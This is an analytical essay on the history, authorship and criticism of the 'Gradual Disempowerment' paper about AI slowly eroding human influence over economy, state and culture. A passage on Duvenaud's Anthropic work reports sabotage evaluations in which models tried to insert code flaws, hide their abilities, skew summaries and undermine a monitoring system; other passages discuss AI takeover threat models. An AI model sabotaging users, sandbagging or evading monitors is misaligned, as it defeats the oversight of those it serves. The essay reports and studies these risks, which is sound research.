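Alexander applied the idea to a company in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he said was inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. The company, which makes batteries for electric cars, replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. It still serves its shareholders and the families who buy the cars. Alexander then replaced these people too. Banks run by algorithms lend the company money, and it makes batteries for trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

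This is very similar to the last stage of relative disempowerment in the paper, where almost all economic activity serves AI systems. Alexander is especially clear about customers, whom Kulveit left out of his argument in May 2024. But Alexander presented his story as speculation and explained little about how a family would stop buying cars.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss Alexander's 2016 essay but don't list his *Meditations on Moloch* in their references. That essay may still have had an influence. ACS wrote about "molochs" in 2022, and Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he didn't want "race to the bottom Molochian dynamics" to decide humanity's future. By then the word was so common among people working on AI risk that they could use it without thinking of the essay.

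Christiano explained the loss of control differently. In the first half of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argued that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they can't. A police force could use it to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. A company could use it to raise profits without giving customers more of what they want. These measures work reasonably well as long as nobody pursues them too effectively. As AI systems improve, the measures diverge from the real goals, until "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

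That is almost exactly the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. It also supports their claim that AI could pursue harmful incentives more effectively than human staff did. But while Christiano attributes the outcome to AI systems aiming at the wrong target, they argue that institutions could gradually stop serving people even if every AI system aimed at whatever its operator wanted, because the operators would have less reason to care about them.

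Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory of natural selection to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how successfully variants spread. Hendrycks argued that AI development meets all three conditions, because developers try many designs and build on the ones that do well. He expected competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that are selfish and good at gaining influence.

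When Robert Wiblin brought up this paper in the 80,000 Hours interview, he connected it to GPT-4o. OpenAI had tried to retire the model when it released GPT-5, but kept it because so many users had become attached to it. Wiblin suggested that GPT-4o was fitter than its makers had realised. Duvenaud agreed, but added that this wasn't yet disempowerment, since people had asked for something and got it. He was worried about a later stage when people make fewer of the decisions, so their wishes have less effect on which models survive. Hendrycks was concerned with which AI systems would spread, while the 2025 paper also has to explain what happens to the institutions that use them.

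The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh came closest to the paper's overall framing. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasted "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust. These harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Like Kulveit and colleagues, she thought researchers were paying too much attention to sudden disasters. But in her account society breaks down because it has become fragile, whereas in gradual disempowerment the economy and the state may work better than ever but no longer serve people.

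Together, these writers had described nearly every step of the economic argument, and several had described the final loss of control. None of them had compared the economy, the state and culture and argued that all three serve people because they depend on people. The paper's originality lies mostly in this comparison and in the claim that failures in one system would spread to the others. Duvenaud said on 80,000 Hours that he wasn't claiming he and his co-authors were the first to examine the problem, only that it was "massively understudied".

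### Duvenaud's question about success

Duvenaud came to the problem from technical work. He told AXRP that he had been a professor at the University of Toronto since 2016, and that around 2017 he and his colleague Roger Grosse decided to try to contribute to AI safety. He later spent a year and a half at Anthropic, where he ran a team that tested whether AI models could secretly sabotage the people using them.

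The team began with narrow tests, such as whether a model could coordinate with copies of itself. Duvenaud found it hard to tell from these whether a model was safe. He compared it to saying that a bank robber needs level four in lockpicking and level five in social engineering, when a real robber might find a way in that requires neither. So the team began testing whole attacks. In one test, a model tried to push people towards a bad decision while summarising information for them. In others, it tried to insert flaws into code, hide its abilities, or undermine a system that was monitoring another model.

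The models mostly used obvious tricks, such as playing down the arguments on one side, and people usually noticed. But Duvenaud pointed out that if the task involves tens of thousands of pages, people at some point have to trust the model. This limits human oversight even when the model is honest, though he didn't connect it to gradual disempowerment himself.

During those years he had also been asking people who worked on technical safety what the plan was if they aligned AGI and avoided every catastrophe. People would presumably lose their jobs and then live in a civilisation that didn't need them and had incentives "to gradually marginalize us". He compared them to residents of an old people's home. Nobody wishes the residents any harm, but they use resources that the rest of the economy could use elsewhere.

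Daniel Filan raised the objection that people would own the AI systems and could tell them to prevent anything bad. Duvenaud answered by comparing people to monkeys, which have human activists who sincerely want to help them and sometimes get land set aside for them. But the activists aren't very powerful, and their power doesn't grow the way a company's does. Aligned AI systems might likewise slow people's decline without stopping it.

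The comparison is weaker than it looks because people would start out owning the companies and writing the laws, which monkeys never did. Filan made the related point that a world of aligned AI systems is more like one in which every human is an animal rights activist. Duvenaud replied that people would still be in an unstable position, because if things went against them, they couldn't strike, stage a coup or organise politically to recover what they had lost.

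Filan recorded this conversation at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop in October 2024, the week Duvenaud finished at Anthropic and about three months before the paper was published. Duvenaud, a co-author, already claimed that people's safety depends on being needed, and he didn't attribute this to Kulveit or mention hierarchical agency. He said Critch had written about a week and a half earlier that technical alignment was no longer especially neglected. Duvenaud agreed, and thought the question of what to do after AGI was much more neglected. The date and subject suggest that he meant Critch's essay forecasting industrial dehumanisation.

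This gives the rival account some support, since Duvenaud's own words show that he was reading Critch while the paper was probably in preparation. But he said he had been asking his question for longer than his time at Anthropic, so he can't have got it from Critch's essay. And by October 2024 he may already have been working on the paper with Kulveit, in which case some of what he told Filan could have come from their discussions.

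In 2025 he described the starting point to 80,000 Hours in more political terms. He used to ask people at AI companies how an aligned AGI would end up running a country. He expected governments to demand a version that never refused their orders, which would force the companies to align it with the government instead of the public. This worry about who controls the AI system leads fairly naturally to asking what keeps a government aligned with its citizens.

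### What the other authors brought

Nora Ammann was the co-author with the closest institutional ties to Kulveit. ACS thanked her for comments on its 2022 announcement, and she listed the group as one of her affiliations on the paper. She had also co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), a research programme that brought researchers from fields such as ecology, neuroscience, economics and law into AI alignment, on the theory that what they knew about natural and social systems would also apply to AI.

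This is close to Kulveit's hope for a single theory of companies, organisms and minds. In the essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Ammann also asked when it is legitimate for an AI system to change what a person values. The same question would apply to a government or a chatbot that slowly teaches people to want less influence. These interests only resemble the themes of the paper's sections on culture and on states, and Ammann's share in those sections isn't documented in Duvenaud's interviews.

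Deger Turan led the AI Objectives Institute, which the computer scientist Peter Eckersley had founded. Eckersley was interested in the parallel between AI systems and markets. Both can do harm when what they optimise for differs from what people want. A factory that raises its profits by polluting a river resembles an AI system that earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. On this view, the economy already has an alignment problem, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes it the same way. The founding idea was Eckersley's, so it is better evidence of the institute's outlook than of what Turan himself contributed.

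Turan's later work is better documented. According to Duvenaud's 80,000 Hours interview, he and Kulveit were among a group trying to build a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", which would turn the paper's claims into questions that forecasters could answer. By then Turan was chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, so the project suited him. Duvenaud thought it would be very difficult. He had once suggested watching for a fall in sexually transmitted diseases, which might mean that people had become isolated from one another but could equally mean that medicine had improved.

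Krueger brought a commitment to advocacy as well as the multi/multi setting. *David Krueger*, a CSER profile from his time at the University of Cambridge, describes his aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through outreach and advocacy as well as technical research. Duvenaud recalled that Krueger goes to a major machine-learning conference in T-shirts with the slogan "Just don't build AGI". Not building AGI is a simpler answer to gradual disempowerment than any theory of how institutions should treat their members.

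### Who wrote what?

The argument about culture is the only part of the paper that Duvenaud attributes to a particular author in his interviews. On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin called it the most original of the paper's three arguments, and Duvenaud said that Kulveit was "really the person who pushed for this and developed this thesis in the paper". This is strong evidence because Duvenaud was crediting a co-author rather than himself. The attribution also fits Kulveit's earlier writing about culture, whereas Critch's production web has nothing comparable.

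So the argument about culture counts against the rival account. But it doesn't clearly support hierarchical agency, because theories of cultural evolution don't need to treat a culture as an agent.

The economic argument is much harder to attribute. Critch had published most of it, Krueger had worked with Critch, Kulveit had his own version, and Duvenaud had arrived at something similar by asking what would follow success. The paper could therefore have contained this argument even if Kulveit had never thought about hierarchical agency. The argument about states falls in between. Kulveit had applied his reasoning to states by May 2024, but Duvenaud had also long feared what governments would do with obedient AI.

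Duvenaud doesn't explain in either of his interviews how the six authors came together, who proposed the paper, or who drafted which section. Raymond Douglas is the least visible of the six, although the paper's first page credits him and Kulveit with equal contributions. He has discussed the paper on Forethought's podcast and led some of the follow-up work. A few months after publication, he set out projects for other people to take up in *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects*, because readers had become more interested in solutions than in further accounts of how things might go wrong. He thanked Duvenaud, Krueger and Kulveit for their continuing discussions, and wrote that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in ten to twenty hours, a much more modest aim than Kulveit's search for a new branch of mathematics.

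## How much hierarchical agency remains in the published argument?

*Gradual Disempowerment* and its appendix never use the terms "hierarchical agency" or "superagent". The paper also doesn't cite Kulveit's earlier writing or anything else by ACS. Several passages fit his earlier ideas, but most fit simpler ideas equally well, and nearly all of the argument works without assuming that a company or a state is an agent. That assumption starts to matter when someone proposes to solve the problem by giving every person a loyal AI, an idea Kulveit criticised in a later post.

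### Traces in the paper

The clearest trace of hierarchical agency is in the discussion of states, where Kulveit and colleagues consider states that serve themselves instead of their citizens. Taken literally, this means that a state has interests of its own, but people also call a ministry self-serving when its officials protect their own interests, such as their jobs and budgets. The difference matters only once AI systems have replaced the officials. If the ministry still fought for its budget then, it would be hard to name anyone whose interest it was serving.

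In its section on culture, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes ideas and customs that exploit their "hosts", the people who carry them. This resembles Kulveit's 2018 remark that people are a substrate for ideas, but the paper bases its account on theories of cultural evolution, which don't require ideas to have goals.

Other traces are weaker. Kulveit and colleagues mention "civilization-scale multi-agent dynamics" in the introduction, but a game theorist could use that phrase about any large group of agents without thinking that the group was itself an agent. They discuss Leggett's paper, which treats the market as a superintelligent machine, as related work and don't adopt its view as a premise. They also call economies, states and cultures "aligned" or "misaligned", as if these were AI systems, but they define a system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, and something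 that isn't an agent, such as a bridge, could do that.

Kulveit's research programme is easiest to recognise in the proposals near the end of the paper. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on the relationship between humans and larger multi-agent systems, the "vertical" relationship that ACS had said game theory neglects. They also propose a field of "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to preserve human values and influence in a society of many people and AI systems. ACS had planned a project on "ecosystems of AI services" in 2022, so the two are probably connected. If so, the paper mostly presents hierarchical agency as research still to be done, and doesn't use it to show that the danger exists.

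"Gradual Disempowerment" may omit the vocabulary for several reasons. No formal theory existed to cite, and some of the co-authors had reached similar conclusions by other routes. Readers would also have found the paper harder to accept if they first had to believe that companies have goals of their own. Kulveit himself still held the idea. When he defended the paper on LessWrong, he wrote that chief executives and prime ministers often find themselves serving "institutional superagents" instead of directing them.

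### An argument from incentives and an argument from agents

The paper's reasoning supports two arguments that are easy to run together. In the incentive version, only people make choices, and AI systems do what their operators want:

1. The people who run companies, governments and media respond mainly to the rewards in front of them, such as profit, re-election and a large audience.
2. These rewards currently give them reasons to serve other people, because they need workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and viewers.
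3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
4. Organisations that use the substitute outcompete those that don't.
5. The same rewards then give the people in charge less reason to serve everyone else, while strikes, boycotts and votes lose some of their force.
6. Nobody can reverse this alone, and coordinated attempts fail because they depend on institutions that are changing in the same way.

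Most of the language in Kulveit and colleagues' paper fits a version of the argument without superagents, in which people lose influence although nobody wanted this to happen. The conclusion, for instance, describes actors "following their local incentives". Later writers have also restated the argument without superagents. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that gradually optimise human judgement out of their decisions.

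The agent version, which is closer to what Kulveit told AXRP in May 2024, starts from the institutions:

1. Corporations and states are agents, by the test of the intentional stance.
2. Their goals overlap with those of their owners, staff and citizens but aren't identical to them.
3. They currently think with human brains, so they need people and can't easily do things that people refuse to do.
4. They can keep their goals while they move their thinking to AI.
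5. The move increases their power by at least as much as AI increases the power of individuals.

Corporations and states would then pursue their own goals more effectively and have less reason to accommodate anyone. This version doesn't need premise 6 of the incentive version. If a company is an agent with its own goals, it can work against people even when they coordinate well, just as a strong country can defeat a well-organised weak one.

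The table compares how far each version supports the main conclusions.

| Conclusion | Incentive version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose bargaining power | Supports it | Supports it, but isn't needed |
| Governments funded by AI profits have less reason to serve citizens | Supports it | Supports it, but isn't needed |
| A company or state that keeps relying on people falls behind | Supports it | Isn't needed |
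| A loyal AI for every person would not be enough | Supports it only if agreements remain hard to reach or enforce | Supports it if institutions gain more from AI than individuals do |
| Even owners and officials lose control | Supports it only if competition forces them to give control up | Supports it, because they already partly serve the institution |

The last conclusion is the hardest for the incentive version to support. Suppose a shipping company is fully automated but still belongs to ten thousand shareholders, and its expansion is starting to ruin the coast where many of them live. They can vote to stop the expansion. The usual explanation for why they don't is that a competitor would take over the routes and ruin the coast anyway. This explanation is weaker if the shareholders of all the shipping companies can make a binding agreement. If they fail to agree, the likely result is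 that a few rich owners hold most of the power, which is bad for everybody else but isn't the disempowerment of humanity.

In the agent version, the company could obstruct its shareholders. Its systems would select the reports they read, draft the resolutions they vote on and recommend board candidates. Nobody would have to program the company to resist them, as long as it kept growth as its goal and pursued it well.

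Selection could produce much the same result without agency, as in Critch's production web, if companies that consult their shareholders closely grow more slowly. So the conclusion doesn't strictly require agency, but the agent version makes a different prediction about reform. If a government passes a law to protect shareholders, selection leads to a way round it only after many companies have tried different things and some have happened to succeed. An agent might anticipate the law and lobby against it before it passed. Companies already do this, but for now they rely on human lobbyists to anticipate laws, so it isn't evidence about what an automated company would do.

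### A representative for everyone

One of the paper's proposals is to develop AI delegates "who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity". A delegate might read the contracts its owner is about to sign, follow legislation on their behalf and negotiate with other people's delegates. On 4 June 2025, just over four months after the paper appeared, Kulveit (2025) argued in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such systems would help only at the margin. Because he argued this in his own terms, the post is a good test of what the agent version adds.

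His first reason is that people aren't the only agents in the world. Corporations and states are also "goal-oriented strategic entities". Egregores, which are shared ideologies or movements described as if they had goals of their own, are too, to some extent. He asks readers to imagine that humans currently have about 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. He says the numbers are only illustrative, and he leaves out egregores for simplicity.

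Kulveit then asks whether corporations and states would have AI representatives too. If they wouldn't, somebody has to explain how every citizen could get a loyal AI while the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate it got none, which he finds strange given how much is being invested. If they did have representatives, these probably wouldn't all be equally capable. Everyone might be guaranteed some minimum, but those who could pay for more computation would have far more powerful representatives.

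Kulveit expects this to be worse than the inequality that already exists. If you sue a large company today, it can afford better lawyers than you can, but they are still human. You have some chance of outwitting a company whose thinking is limited by what its best person can do. He expects that chance to shrink when your cheap model faces the best model the company can buy, running with as much computation as the company wants.

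Kulveit also thinks that corporations would gain more from the change than people would. In his words, "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A human brain is well suited to running one person but not a corporation, which has to spread its thinking across many people, losing information and waiting for decisions along the way. An insurance company may take weeks to settle a claim because an assessor, a lawyer and a manager each have to read the file. AI systems that share the file and a common purpose could avoid most of this delay. The claimant already knows what they want, so they have no such delay to remove.

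The company would keep its advantage even if its representatives were no more capable than yours. It could have many of them, all designed to work together. Individuals' representatives would each serve someone with different goals, so they might have much more trouble acting as a group. Suppose a landlord with 5,000 flats wants to raise rents, and every tenant has an AI negotiator. The landlord's systems all work toward that one goal. Some tenants want low rents, others would pay more for repairs, and others plan to move out in the spring. The tenants could form a union and give it an AI, but the union would be another superagent, and they'd have to make sure it served them.

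### A worked illustration

Kulveit doesn't say how much AI would increase anyone's agency. The following calculation starts from his illustrative split and uses invented multipliers. Suppose AI doubles the effective agency of individuals and multiplies that of corporations and states by five:

- Individuals: 60 × 2 = 120
- Corporations: 20 × 5 = 100
- States: 20 × 5 = 100

The total rises from 100 to 320, and people's share falls from 60% to 120 ÷ 320 = 37.5%. Individuals have become twice as capable and still lost their majority. In general, if r is the institutions' multiplier divided by the individuals' multiplier, people's share is

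60 ÷ (60 + 40r).

Here r is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. People keep their 60% if r is 1, and they lose their majority if r is greater than 1.5. If the multipliers were swapped, with five for individuals and two for institutions, r would be 0.4 and people's share would rise to about 79%, so whether their share rises or falls depends on which group has the larger multiplier.

Several developments could make r smaller than Kulveit expects. A government could limit how much computation companies use against individuals, for instance in court. Extra intelligence might also bring diminishing returns. If a cheap model can already find every relevant precedent in a tenancy dispute, a model a hundred times more expensive may not do much better. Finally, a reader who replied to *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argued that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much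 better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantages.

Kulveit concedes that the effect of unequal intelligence isn't clear, and that it would be good to have a theory of which bargains agents of different ability can reach. ACS had tried to study the question experimentally by having AI systems negotiate and look for compromises, but it cut this work to almost nothing for lack of funding. So premise 5 of the agent version, that institutions gain at least as much as individuals, is supported by an argument but little evidence.

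The calculation also rests on the questionable assumption that none of the agency of corporations and states belongs to people. A pension fund, for example, acts largely for its members. Suppose people effectively direct half of what institutions do. They then begin with 60% + 20% = 80% of all agency. After the change they have 37.5% directly and half of the remaining 62.5%, or about 69% in total. They lose about 11 percentage points instead of 22.5, and they keep a clear majority. On this assumption, the important question is whether people will still direct half of what institutions do once AI systems run them. Another reader raised the same difficulty by asking why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their shareholders.

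The single figure for "individuals" also doesn't show how agency is divided among them. A third reader pointed out that the more capital people have, the more efficiently they can make it grow. Even if companies and states had no AI representatives and everyone's adviser were equally intelligent, the richest people's advisers could pursue strategies that nobody else could afford. The reader thought this might disempower more than 99% of humanity. In the calculation, humans could keep their 60% while nearly all of it passed to a few thousand of them. That would still be a disaster for most people, and one can worry about it without believing in superagents.

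A falling share matters more in some situations than in others. In a lawsuit or an auction for land, only relative strength counts, so a person whose capability doubles is worse off if their opponent's grows fivefold. If the same person wants to learn Portuguese or find out what is causing a rash, the doubling simply helps. The illustration therefore fits relative disempowerment well, but it points to absolute disempowerment only if people must compete with institutions for things they need to live.

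### A state that serves its citizens

Kulveit concludes that technology alone won't be enough, and that people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". This is a surprising remedy, because states are among the agents he expects to outgrow their need for people. In the illustration, a state that took power back from corporations would leave individuals no better off if it kept that power for itself. The remedy works only if the state is good to its citizens for some reason other than needing them, and Kulveit doesn't suggest one in the post.

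One reader had already proposed a more specific arrangement, in which the government would run a system that gives every citizen an equally powerful AI they can adjust to their own values. These representatives would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. The reader agreed with Kulveit that a free-for-all would go badly, and therefore thought the government would have to ban it. Besides favouring states and companies, a free-for-all would favour wealthy people with faster AI systems and reckless people who let their systems act without supervision. The proposed arrangement would remove the problem of unequal representatives, but citizens would depend on the government to keep the rules and the ban in place.

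This is where hierarchical agency has most to contribute. Kulveit wanted to write down what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its subagents, and a state that still empowered citizens it no longer needed would be a clear example. Without such a theory, people would have to rely on familiar methods such as constitutions, independent courts and term limits. These work mostly by giving officials reasons to behave well, so they belong to the incentive version. It's uncertain how well they would work if most officials were AI systems, although an AI system may be easier to inspect and test than a minister.

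Another reader was less worried about losing power, arguing that if nearly all AI systems really valued human survival and wellbeing, they might treat people as well as people treat their pets. New technology might also let those who disliked the arrangement leave for self-sufficient space colonies. The comparison with pets implies that people would lose their influence, since even a dog with an excellent life has no say in whether its family moves to another country. The reader disputes only whether this loss would be terrible.

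### When the ideology is the agent

Kulveit also doubts AI representatives because culture shapes what people want. He thinks nearly all purely economic solutions to gradual disempowerment fail to account for where human preferences come from. Even with equal computing power, a representative that is perfectly faithful to what a person wants can leave them with no influence if their culture has taught them not to want any.

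In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit examines one way people could come to want this. Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit thinks this view is false and dangerous, but he mainly asks why it might spread whether or not it is true. To answer that, he sets aside most of what individuals think and choose, and treats ideologies as things that evolve.

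His explanation begins with psychological tension. An engineer at an AI company may know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic and still work to make it more capable. She wants to think of herself as a good person. She may also grieve that people could become obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side and believe that technological progress has usually made life better. She is drawn to ideas that resolve these conflicts, such as the idea that AI systems are humanity's children and deserve to inherit the world. If that is true, her work is admirable and the future will be good.

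Kulveit connects this to predictive processing, the theory of the brain he had used in 2018. Ideas become part of a person's model of the world, and the brain favours those that reduce conflict within the model. Across a population, people keep combining old ideas and passing on the combinations that appeal to them, so an ideology can form without anyone designing it. Kulveit thinks the materials for successionism already exist, including contempt for human cruelty, the wish to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings, and claims about the direction of history.

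Kulveit notes that ideas, like corporations, can now run on language models as well as human brains, and that chatbot personas can hold beliefs and spread them. In his account, the unmoderated personas that last are those that get help from users, for example by claiming to be conscious or forming an emotional bond. But AI companies want assistants that seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit says the overall effect of these opposing pressures is unclear, though he expects it to favor ideas about AI consciousness and rights.

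This account depends on even less agency than the one about corporations. A company can form a plan and carry it out because it has procedures for making decisions, whereas successionism has no central body to make them. Kulveit writes that cultural evolution is "actively seeking" certain stories, but his explanation requires only that people repeat the stories that comfort them. His argument is about selection, and it is closer to Boyd and Richerson's models than to a theory of superagents.

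Kulveit's explanation is also difficult to test. He quotes people who hold successionist views, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Richard Sutton, but the quotes don't show that tension made anyone adopt those views. He lists other beliefs that would relieve the same tension, such as that the risk is low or that it's better for responsible people to build AI first, and says that successionism is a less common response. He doesn't claim to know which combination of ideas will spread furthest. The same explanation could also apply to people who warn about AI, since they can also see themselves as heroes.

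Kulveit hopes that awareness of the process will act as a weak "antibody" by making people suspicious of elegant arguments in which they happen to be the hero. He also wants better ideologies that favour humanity, but thinks they shouldn't rest on the claim that AI will never be very capable, because that claim won't hold up as the systems improve. Three of his co-authors, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Raymond Douglas, commented on the post, so they were still discussing the cultural side of the argument with him after the paper was published.

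## What did alignment researchers object to, and how did the authors reply?

Many objections to the paper were that something would keep people in control after AI had replaced their work, such as ownership of capital, the vote, or honest advice from the AI systems themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post about his conversations on the subject, Kulveit complained that such answers tend to shift the problem from one part of society to another. When he explained how people could lose economic power, the people he talked to said the state would redistribute. When he explained why a state might lose interest in redistribution, they said culture and democratic institutions would prevent that. If he raised doubts about culture, they looked for an economic or political remedy. He thought each answer was reasonable on its own, but that all these protections would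 weaken together as society relied less on humans.

A critic can answer this complaint by naming one protection that would hold even if the others failed. Tom Davidson proposed ownership as that protection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that are also one of the most detailed critiques of the paper.

### Would the owners of capital stay in charge?

Davidson objects to the incentive version of the argument, in which only people make choices, and specifically to the step from lost wages to a powerless humanity. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income will go to the people who own capital. Even AI systems that earned wages might save little, because companies can quickly build more computing power, and competition between copies would push pay down to the cost of running them. If they still earned more than that,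 governments could tax most of it and give the money to people. Owners who lacked the expertise to manage their investments could have an AI do it. Davidson expects a small fraction of humanity to own most of the capital, which he regards as a serious risk, but he argues that some people would still be in control.

Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership may protect people less than it seems to. Investors would struggle to hold a representative slice of an economy that technology was rapidly transforming. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. And an institution can collect income in someone's name while giving them little say over it. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of control over the charges and could spend the money, but the present king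 has almost no control over the taxes collected in his name.

Davidson asked why property would depend on the state any more than it does now. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, said that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This explains well why losing property would do more damage in an economy without wages, but not why the state would let it happen, so Kulveit still needs his separate argument about states.

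The same participant noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. But someone else pointed out that the investment rules would exclude AI systems at least as firmly. The rules would mainly enrich the humans who qualify to invest, which is the concentration of power that Davidson predicted.

Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supported the paper in his essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but thought it needed a seventh assumption, that AI systems will increasingly act outside any owner's effective control because people who set their systems free to pursue a goal will beat those who supervise them. Davidson had considered something similar but concluded that he could stop supervising his AI systems altogether and still tell them to make as much money as possible for him, since checking their work would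 put him at a competitive disadvantage but keeping the profits would not.

Davidson seems right that competition doesn't require owners to give up their property. But an owner who never checks on their AI systems depends entirely on those systems continuing to work for them, so under Mowshowitz's assumption, the dispute about ownership becomes a dispute about how reliably AI systems stay aligned.

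Two economic models help separate these issues. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which capital's share of income approaches 100% once AI can do all the work, so who owns capital determines who receives income. A government can spread the proceeds through a basic income, but to sustain this it has to tie the payments to total capital income. Capital owners would have an incentive to lobby for slower growth in the payments.

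Suppose a basic income starts at 30% of all capital income, and capital income then grows by 10% a year while the payments grow by 5%. After twenty years, recipients are about 2.7 times as rich as they were, but their share has fallen to 30% × (1.05 ÷ 1.10)²⁰, or about 12%. This is relative disempowerment, and recipients might not object until it was well advanced.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) measures human economic power more narrowly, as the human share of all labour income:

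P = wₕLₕ ÷ (wₕLₕ + wₐLₐ),

where w is a wage, L an amount of labour, and the subscripts h and a stand for humans and AGI. The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AGI does more of the work, so that wₕ = e^(−λLₐ), while AGI's wages rise in proportion to 1 − e^(−λLₐ). If λ is 3, both wage scales are 1 and AGI does half the work, the human wage is about 0.22 and AGI's is 0.78, so humans do half the work for 22% of the pay. The decline follows from the curve that the model assumes. The measure also leaves out income from capital, so by this definition a person who owned every machine in the world and did no work would have no economic power. It can't tell us whether owners would keep control.

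### Would consumers keep control of culture?

Davidson extends his argument about ownership to culture. AI systems may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still decide what succeeds. Those who fall for addictive or manipulative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. He claims only that the paper hasn't shown why this would fail, not that it makes culture safe.

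Kulveit replied that culture largely creates people's preferences, as he had argued in his post on AI representatives. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but, he said, can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people would still own and control the AI systems that produced culture. Another participant answered that people already choose to produce clickbait because it pays.

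One reader made a case for optimism based on pre-revolutionary France. French aristocrats read Voltaire, although he was hostile to them, partly because witty writers were scarce and none of the aristocracy's few defenders was as good. The reader argued that AI could end that scarcity. Even if groups that favour humans paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their work might be almost as engaging as the rest, and human readers might prefer it.

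The reader's argument works only if people start out wanting to remain in control. If their culture has already led them not to want this, as with the ideologies Kulveit describes that welcome AI replacing humanity, they may prefer the other 99%. So Kulveit has a good answer to the claim that spending power is enough, though neither side has much evidence about how far AI could change what people want.

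### Would voters keep their influence?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, considers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment. It answers that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

By itself, this is the kind of answer Kulveit complained about, since it relies on the state just when the state needs its citizens less. A short story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a cruder way for the vote to lose its value. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon produce and consume most goods. Humans become a minority of the electorate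 and have little power even as a bloc.

A commenter on Kulveit's post found this kind of scenario unlikely. The commenter argued that an AI system with a right to its own earnings costs more to use than one without, so few powerful societies would grant such rights before they were confident that the systems were aligned. This is a good objection to the robot scenario, but the paper's own argument doesn't depend on robots voting, because elections could continue while governments lost their reasons to respond to them.

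Another commenter asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work. This question is harder for the incentive version, which says that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. One reply was that workers care about relatives and friends who can't contribute. That would explain why a retired miner gets a pension, but this protection depends on someone else having influence and may not last if nobody does. The same person added that societies have also used genocide and eugenics against people they considered useless. The history is too mixed to show that institutions must need people in order to treat them well.

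*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that institutions serve people as well as the paper assumes. Mowshowitz similarly thinks institutions often do a terrible job and survive because today's societies have a large surplus to waste. The paper could concede this and still argue that things would get worse. The objection is a bigger problem for its remedies, which depend on institutions that can still correct themselves.

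### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Davidson largely accepts that governments could neglect citizens they no longer need. He calls the result power concentration, because officials, executives and large shareholders would gain. He doesn't see how the process would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies unless their AI systems were misaligned. These leaders are few, and they would have the motive and the means to protect themselves.

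Kulveit's reply depends on the agent version of the argument, in which companies and states have goals of their own. He denied that a few dozen people really control such institutions, and expected an institution's AI systems to serve the institution instead of its nominal head. If the US government's AI systems are loyal to the state as a whole, officials end up approving decisions they don't really make. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to fight that.

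Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. The second question is difficult for Kulveit. A state's constitutional promises to its citizens are as much a part of the institution as its pursuit of revenue, so he would need to show why its AI systems would favour revenue.

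One reader objected to Kulveit's use of the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power, pointing out that English kings hadn't lost their power gradually. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, James II was deposed, and the American colonies left by force. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to other kings, including Louis XVI. The reader thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to the usual takeover scenario.

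Another reader argued that kings were useful to medieval lords because royal courts settled disputes among the lords, and that kings lost this justification when they gathered real power for themselves. This fits the idea that rulers last while others need them, but the lords could also remove a king by force, so the example doesn't show that a ruler can lose power without anyone taking it.

On this objection, Davidson's case against the incentive version of the argument is stronger than Kulveit's defense of it. The agent version gives Kulveit a possible answer, but most of the evidence for that version comes from institutions that still depend on people to operate.

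### Would honest AI advisers be enough?

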